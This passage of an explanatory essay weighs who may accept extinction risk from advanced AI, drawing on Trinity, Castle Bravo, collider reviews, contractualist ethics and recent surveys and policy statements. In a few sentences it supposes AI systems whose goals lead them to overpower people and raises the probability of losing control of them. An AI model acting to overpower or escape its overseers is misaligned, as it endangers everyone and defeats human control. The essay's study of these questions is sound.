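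Percy Bridgman, another Nobel laureate in physics, took a stricter position before the US Navy's 1946 atomic tests, one of which was to be under water. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak. His main fear was that the public would turn against science if it later learned that physicists had relied on flimsy evidence. Bethe wrote in the *Bulletin* the same month that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that any improved bomb would need its own detailed review before a test.

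Trinity is better evidence of how few people may decide such a question. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the episode in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the physicists told America's civilian leaders about the possible danger, and the 1946 report stayed secret until the 1970s. In Germany, the subject did reach Hitler. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and received no clear answer. According to Nautilus, the German project failed to advance because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because of this concern.

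The American physicists could defend their silence by saying they had investigated the danger and found none, but AI developers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more cannot make that defense.

### Castle Bravo and the particle colliders

The Berkeley physicists were wrong about another fusion question that summer. Bethe told Horgan they had thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found it very difficult. This error made fusion look easier than it was, so the same error in the atmospheric calculation would have exaggerated the danger.

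In 1954, by contrast, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb underestimated its yield. They expected six megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. *Experiment in Annihilation* cites press figures from the time, which put the forecast at four to six megatons and the yield at about 14. The designers had treated the heavier form of lithium in the fuel as inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout from the test reached several hundred people.

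An underestimate of fusion energy as large as the one made for Castle Bravo would have more than canceled the ignition report's lowest safety factor, 1.6. The atmosphere would still not have burned, because no bomb could reach the temperature at which the margin was that small. Konopinski and his colleagues had also deliberately overstated the fusion rate, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately. Overstating known dangers protects well against measurement errors, but less well against a reaction that the physicists have wrongly left out, as happened with the heavier lithium isotope at Castle Bravo.

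Particle colliders later raised a similar question, because some people feared that collisions might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York commissioned a safety review of its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, published in 1999, and CERN later had physicists review the Large Hadron Collider. One of the reviewers' main arguments was that cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the machines can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so many times already.

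The simplest version of this argument has two weaknesses. First, the debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually flies off at great speed, while something made in a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Physicists therefore also considered very dense stars, which have survived even though they would stop fast debris. Second, if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The survival of other planets and stars is better evidence.

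Bethe had made a similar argument from the stars in 1946. The common elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, where temperatures reach about 20 million degrees. He reasoned that if the nuclei of these elements reacted easily, they would have burned up there. He treated this only as supplementary evidence, because astronomers infer the temperatures inside stars partly from theory.

### Attempting the same for AI

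The Los Alamos physicists understood the electrical forces between nuclei very well and could calculate the most energy that fusion might release. They made pessimistic assumptions and still found a margin of safety. No comparable theory lets developers predict from an AI's training what goals it will have or what it would do if it could overpower people. If developers copied the Los Alamos method and assumed the worst about everything they hadn't measured, they would probably find that disaster was almost certain.

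AI also has no equivalent of the stars or cosmic rays, because nobody has observed superintelligent machines anywhere. The systems observed so far are weaker than the ones that cause most concern.

AI experts also lack the agreement that the physicists reached. Bethe quickly convinced Teller, who had raised the alarm, but the forecasters and AI experts who debated extinction in 2022 hardly changed their estimates in months of argument. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opens with Fermi's wager, but notes that Bethe had already found that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible. Fermi could joke about the end of the world because his colleagues had good reason to think it wouldn't happen, whereas AI researchers who give a 10% chance of extinction today are usually serious.

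In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" before releasing a very advanced AI. This is the probability that people would lose control of it. The name is a little misleading, because Compton's figure of three in a million was probably a limit, if it existed at all, whereas Tegmark wants an estimate of the risk.

Matheny argues from Trinity that people should assess the risks of powerful technologies before using them, for example when applying AI to missile warning. The lesson is sound, and the physicists came closer to following it than he suggests. AI companies could also copy some of what the physicists did later, such as asking a separate group to redo the analysis and paying for experiments to test its weakest assumption. Breit's group could check the earlier work because both groups were calculating the same physical quantities. But two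 teams studying an AI system would first have to agree on what to measure and how the result bears on the risk of extinction.

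## Consent and the authority to accept risk for everyone

The Los Alamos physicists decided among themselves that the Trinity test was safe enough. AI companies are now making a similar decision for everyone, and many people would object even if the gamble were a good one. A fund manager who stakes a client's savings on an excellent bet without asking has wronged the client, even if the bet wins. Likewise, a calculation that puts the extinction risk p below the threshold p* may show that people would be wise to accept the risk, but it doesn't entitle a company to accept that risk for them.

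The consent objection can't apply to every risk, because people drive to work without asking permission from everyone they might hurt. It needs a standard for when permission is necessary and who can give it. *Consenting to Geoengineering*, by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, examines several standards for geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest parallel to releasing superhuman AI, since both could affect nearly everyone on the planet.

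Wong distinguishes consent that gives an institution the authority to decide for a population from consent that justifies imposing a risk on a particular person. Voters give the first kind when they elect a government, and a patient gives the second by agreeing to an operation. An AI company has neither kind from most of the people it puts at risk.

### Asking everyone

In medicine, patients learn the risks of a treatment and can then refuse it. The same rule for AI would require everyone on Earth to agree. If only one person in a billion refused, eight people would still stop the project.

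The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, as summarized by Häggström, argues that giving every affected person a veto would block any project that affects many people and stop the technological progress that has made people richer. But he also thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people have no veto, because that arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Weaker voting rules avoid the deadlock by overriding some people's limits. Suppose five people would accept extinction risks of at most 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

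| Who has to agree | Highest risk the group would take |
|---|---|
| All five | 0% |
| Four of the five | 0.1% |
| Three of the five | 1% |
| Any one of them | 20% |

AI development is closest to the last row, because a company willing to take the risk can usually proceed unless a government stops it. The choice of rule matters as much here as the choice of γ in Jones's models.

Other problems would remain even if someone could ask everybody for consent. Wong points out that future generations can't consent to anything, that it is hard to inform people about dangers scientists don't understand, and that consent is hardly voluntary when nobody can opt out. Anyone honestly seeking consent to transformative AI would have to tell people that some experts put the risk of death below 1% and others above 50%.

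A rule of unanimous consent needs a default for when people disagree. If everyone can veto building the AI, the default is not to build it. But a dying patient who hopes the AI will lead to a cure might want to veto that default, and the two vetoes can't both succeed.

### Consent that nobody gave

Some theorists infer consent from what people do. They argue that people who already accept one technology have implicitly accepted a new one with a similar level of risk. Starr's comparison of the risks of skiing and electricity supply relies on this inference. Wong objects that it assumes a single objective scale of risk, and values that stay the same over time and across different parts of life. It also gives great power to the experts who claim to know the scale.

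The inference from using a product to accepting its risks is especially weak for extinction, because no consumer product carries a known risk of a few percent that everyone will die. Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone accepts the risk from its successors. A person who cancels her subscription gives up the benefits but faces the same extinction risk, so she has little reason to cancel even if she thinks the risk is outrageous.

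Other theories appeal to what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. Someone could use Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations to argue that a rational person would accept a risk that lengthened her life on average, though Bostrom doesn't claim that this amounts to consent. Wong cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's well-known objection to the authority of agreements that nobody made.

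The answer also depends on what preferences we give the imaginary person. In Jones's models, two rational people with different values of γ can accept very different risks for the same economic growth. Wong expects people to have difficulty agreeing on geoengineering because they have reasonable but incompatible ideas of a good life. A technology that might let them live for 1,400 years would divide them at least as much.

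Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling out gambles than for justifying them. If no informed person with ordinary preferences would accept a risk, a company can hardly claim to be serving people by imposing it. Even if many people would accept the risk, someone still has to ask them before imposing it.

### Votes and governments

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale, but he thinks the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society even if nobody dies. Getting consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says neither condition holds now.

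Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they favor. Those who want citizens to take part directly in decisions tend to insist on explicit consent, while those who favor representative government may accept a decision by elected politicians. Wong also discusses Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer's proposal that geoengineering would be legitimate if approved by legitimate institutions that represented everyone affected and respected people's moral rights.

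No institution clearly meets that standard for AI. The United States, where several of the leading companies are based, has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. An international body could represent more of them. Many of its member governments would not have been elected, but it would still be a great improvement on leaving the decision to a few executives.

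A majority vote doesn't make every risk acceptable. Most people would object if 51% of a town voted to test a dangerous drug on the other 49%. A vote to accept extinction risk from AI would be fairer in one respect, because its supporters would face the same risk of death as its opponents. It would still be unfair if the supporters expected to get most of the benefits.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat it may pose to humanity. Existing rules deal with other problems, such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety. If this argument is right, governments can't avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to companies. They would still have to decide how much risk to allow, since an obligation to regulate doesn't set the limit.

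According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI technologists are trying to set the limits on risk themselves, without democratic deliberation. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mostly gave AI developers the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, but judged other groups to be the most vulnerable to them. Other dangerous industries address this mismatch with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability. Liability is a poor deterrent against extinction risk because nobody would be alive to sue, so governments would have to rely on rules that apply before a system is launched.

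If a company published its risk estimate and its reasons for going ahead, that would help voters and regulators, but it would not count as their permission. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI company publishes a document setting out how its models should behave, it becomes more transparent without becoming accountable to the people the document affects. The article proposes that the public help draft these documents, and a similar process could set a limit on extinction risk.

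*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026), a note on solar geoengineering, argues that others may override a refusal by those who contributed most to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument doesn't transfer easily to AI, because the people who would refuse the gamble didn't cause the problems that AI is supposed to solve, such as aging and cancer.

### What each person could reject

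Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to judge an imposed risk without asking each person for consent. Under this theory, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), the choice is between saving Ann's life and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann has the strongest claim no matter how many people would get headaches.

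Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Rüger explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will probably die.

Frick judges the complaints before anyone knows who will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one 8, so everyone has reason to prefer the risky one. Scanlon originally judged the complaints by the outcome. Some child will almost certainly die from the risky choice, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralyzed leg, so on this view people should choose the safer vaccine. Rüger notes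 that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

On Frick's view, imposing an extinction risk could be justifiable to everyone if it improved everyone's prospects. This applies the threshold rule to each person individually. If each person's life is worth 100 without AI and 125 if AI succeeds, nobody has a complaint against a risk below 20%.

The limit falls from 20% to 11.1% if some people would get nothing from success. At a risk of p, each of them loses 100p on average, while each person who benefits gains 25 − 125p. The loss is larger when p is above 11.1%. Because contractualists don't add up complaints, the limit is the same whether one person or nearly everyone is left out. This protects a single person who would otherwise be outvoted, but it would also let one beneficiary justify an 11% risk to billions of people who gained nothing, which few people would accept.

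Rüger rejects Frick's view for a different reason. In the example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them Zeta. You must let him either kill Zeta or disfigure the other 25, which would lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque instead, any hostage could be in the fatal one. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 9.62 if you let the villain kill that person and 9.52 if you let him disfigure the others. Frick's view now favors the killing, even though the only change is that nobody knows who the victim would be.

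Judging complaints by the outcome avoids this problem but gives no clear answer about extinction. One of the vaccinated children will almost certainly die, whereas an AI with a 2% extinction risk will probably kill nobody. If contractualists give full weight to the complaints people would have if the AI did kill everyone, they must also forbid driving and flying, which can kill people too. If they discount those complaints by the probability of extinction, each has 2% of its full strength, as on Frick's view. Judging by the outcome differs most from Frick's view when an action kills some people and benefits others, and less when everyone lives or dies together.

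Other contractualists have proposed compromises. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. On that view, people could complain about spending years under threat of extinction even if the AI turned out to be harmless. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk estimated from what people know. That would make it hard to judge a finished AI before launch. Its design may already have settled whether it will kill everyone, in which case the objective risk is close to either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which.

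Ordinary risky activities are also easier to justify because the victims can receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging risks only in advance fails to explain why society owes the victims anything. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any payment would have to come beforehand. At a 2% risk, compensation based on Jones's value of life would be about $200,000 for each American, which no AI company could pay.

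### Conflicts between the old and the young

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people should. Suppose the extinction risk is 10% today and would fall to 5% in five years. An elderly woman with a 5% chance of dying each year has about a 23% chance of dying during that wait, while her granddaughter, whose annual chance is 0.1%, has about a 0.5% chance.

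| | Chance of surviving if the launch is now | Chance of surviving if it is in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 90% | 73.5% |
| Granddaughter | 90% | 94.5% |

Waiting lowers the grandmother's chance of reaching the new era by 16.5 percentage points and raises her granddaughter's by 4.5. If only these chances matter and both people count equally, waiting is better only if there are at least four people like the granddaughter for each one like the grandmother. The world has many more young people than that, so waiting is better on average. If people voted in their own interests, a majority would also favor waiting, because the two dates are equally good for someone with a yearly risk of death of about 1.1%, which is typical of people in their sixties, and most people are younger. On Frick's view, the launch should come now however many young people there were, because the grandmother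 has the larger complaint.

Bostrom favors earlier dates partly because many philosophers and economists give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. He finds that people in poor countries, though younger on average, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because their life expectancy is so much lower. He also thinks having few years left may count as a kind of misfortune.

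A twenty-year-old can reply that an eighty-year-old has already had sixty more years of life. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. The example is persuasive because both would otherwise die at the same age, but it is less persuasive when applied to a launch that might kill a child at 10 to save someone who is already 80.

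His argument about the poor assumes that the treatments would reach them. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that rules for risky activities can require protection for people who would otherwise lose and redirect some of the benefits to them. For AI, that might mean a binding promise, made before launch, to provide the cures everywhere. The promise would be worth little unless someone could enforce it against a company or country that controlled a superintelligence.

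Bostrom acknowledges that people's stated preferences may not match these interests, for instance because they care about their families. His argument therefore shows what might benefit the old and the sick, but no one could claim to be acting with their consent without first asking them.

Future people can't consent to the risk. Someone representing them in the decision would probably favor delay, since they could still benefit from a later launch.

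### Deaths from not building

A supporter of AI can make the same objection to a ban. If AI could save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age, a government that banned it would be making a fatal decision for them without their consent, just as a company that built it would be deciding for healthy people.

This reply is partly right. A ban is something governments do, so they can't excuse its effects by saying they merely let people die of natural causes. A regulator that keeps a life-saving drug off the market owes the patients an explanation. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) argues that contractualism gives more support to helping the global poor than to funding projects against existential risk. People already dying of diseases that AI might cure could likewise have stronger complaints than people who face a small added risk.

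Suppose a patient will die without a medicine, and making it would carry a 2% chance of fatally poisoning everyone in town. The townspeople may owe her a great deal, including money for research into a safer method. But her need doesn't clearly entitle the manufacturer to risk their lives without asking them. If they refuse, she will die of her disease, whereas if the manufacturer goes ahead and the poison escapes, it will have killed them.

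Someone who judges policies only by their results will find that distinction unimportant and go back to comparing the number of deaths. Even then, the deaths from delay count against a ban only if AI would have prevented them.

Reversing the starting point tests whether consent matters equally for taking the risk and for refusing it. Suppose a machine already kept everyone young, but had a 2% chance of killing everyone next year unless people switched it off and went back to ordinary aging. Switching it off without asking would seem at least as presumptuous as leaving it on. This suggests that the demand for consent partly reflects a preference for the status quo. That preference is somewhat justified, because people have built their lives around it, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself.

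Building transformative AI and refusing to build it both need a justification that takes seriously the people harmed by that choice. The case for seeking consent first is stronger for building, because extinction is irreversible and a society that waits can still change its mind. Patients who die during the wait can't benefit from a later decision to build, which is a reason to decide promptly and to spend heavily on finding cures by safer means in the meantime.

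### What the public says

Surveys can show whether a company's assumptions about people's preferences are plausible, but they can't substitute for consent. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The researchers put the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, and say that expert assessments of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher.

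If the limit for AI were 150 expected deaths a year, the extinction risk over ten years could be no more than about one in 5.5 million. A 2% risk is more than 100,000 times that. But the answers don't establish such a limit, because people may have been thinking of ordinary AI products, and the comparison with aviation doesn't include a cure for aging.

Noetel (2026), one of the survey's researchers, reports that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protections would increase their trust in AI. This is good evidence that the public wants outside checks, but it doesn't show how much risk people would accept with those checks in place.

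Another Australian poll, in the Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, did mention a trade-off. It offered three options, and 36% of respondents chose "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", up from 28% in August 2025. Another 53% preferred a balanced approach with clear rules to protect people. When the pollsters offered only two choices, support for strict regulation rose to 69%, so a politician could claim that either a third or two-thirds of the public wanted strict rules, depending on the question.

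Americans seem to worry about extinction without giving it much political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

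The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Some of these voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that politicians can't prevent it. Others may not have thought much about the question before answering. Their silence isn't consent, and neither is using a chatbot. But the result supports Häggström's complaint that elections aren't currently about AI risk, so a politician who won one could hardly claim that voters had approved the gamble.

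To learn people's p*, a survey would have to describe the benefits, who would receive them, the risk, and what would happen if people waited or relied on narrower AI. It could then raise the risk until each person refused. The answers would probably depend heavily on the wording, as they do even when AI researchers forecast their own field, but a large difference between the public's median answer and the executives' would be hard to attribute to wording alone.

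### Statements and the White House accord

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Safety and consent were separate requirements, so a safe system would remain banned if the public didn't want it. But the statement doesn't specify an acceptable probability of extinction or what share of the public would have to agree.

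Employees of AI companies have also spoken out, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They may know more about the danger than outsiders do, so their opinions are useful evidence about how large the risk is. But they have no more authority than their employers to accept that risk for everyone else.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a better claim to be an authorization, because an elected president signed it along with the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and none of these measures sets a maximum acceptable probability of extinction. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but those rules may allow a risk that most people would reject.

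A U.S. president can't consent on behalf of people in other countries, who make up most of those at risk. Even for Americans, a president's signature is a weaker form of consent than a law passed after public debate. A legislature that wanted to authorize the risk would have to say how much it allowed, who would check the estimate, and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.
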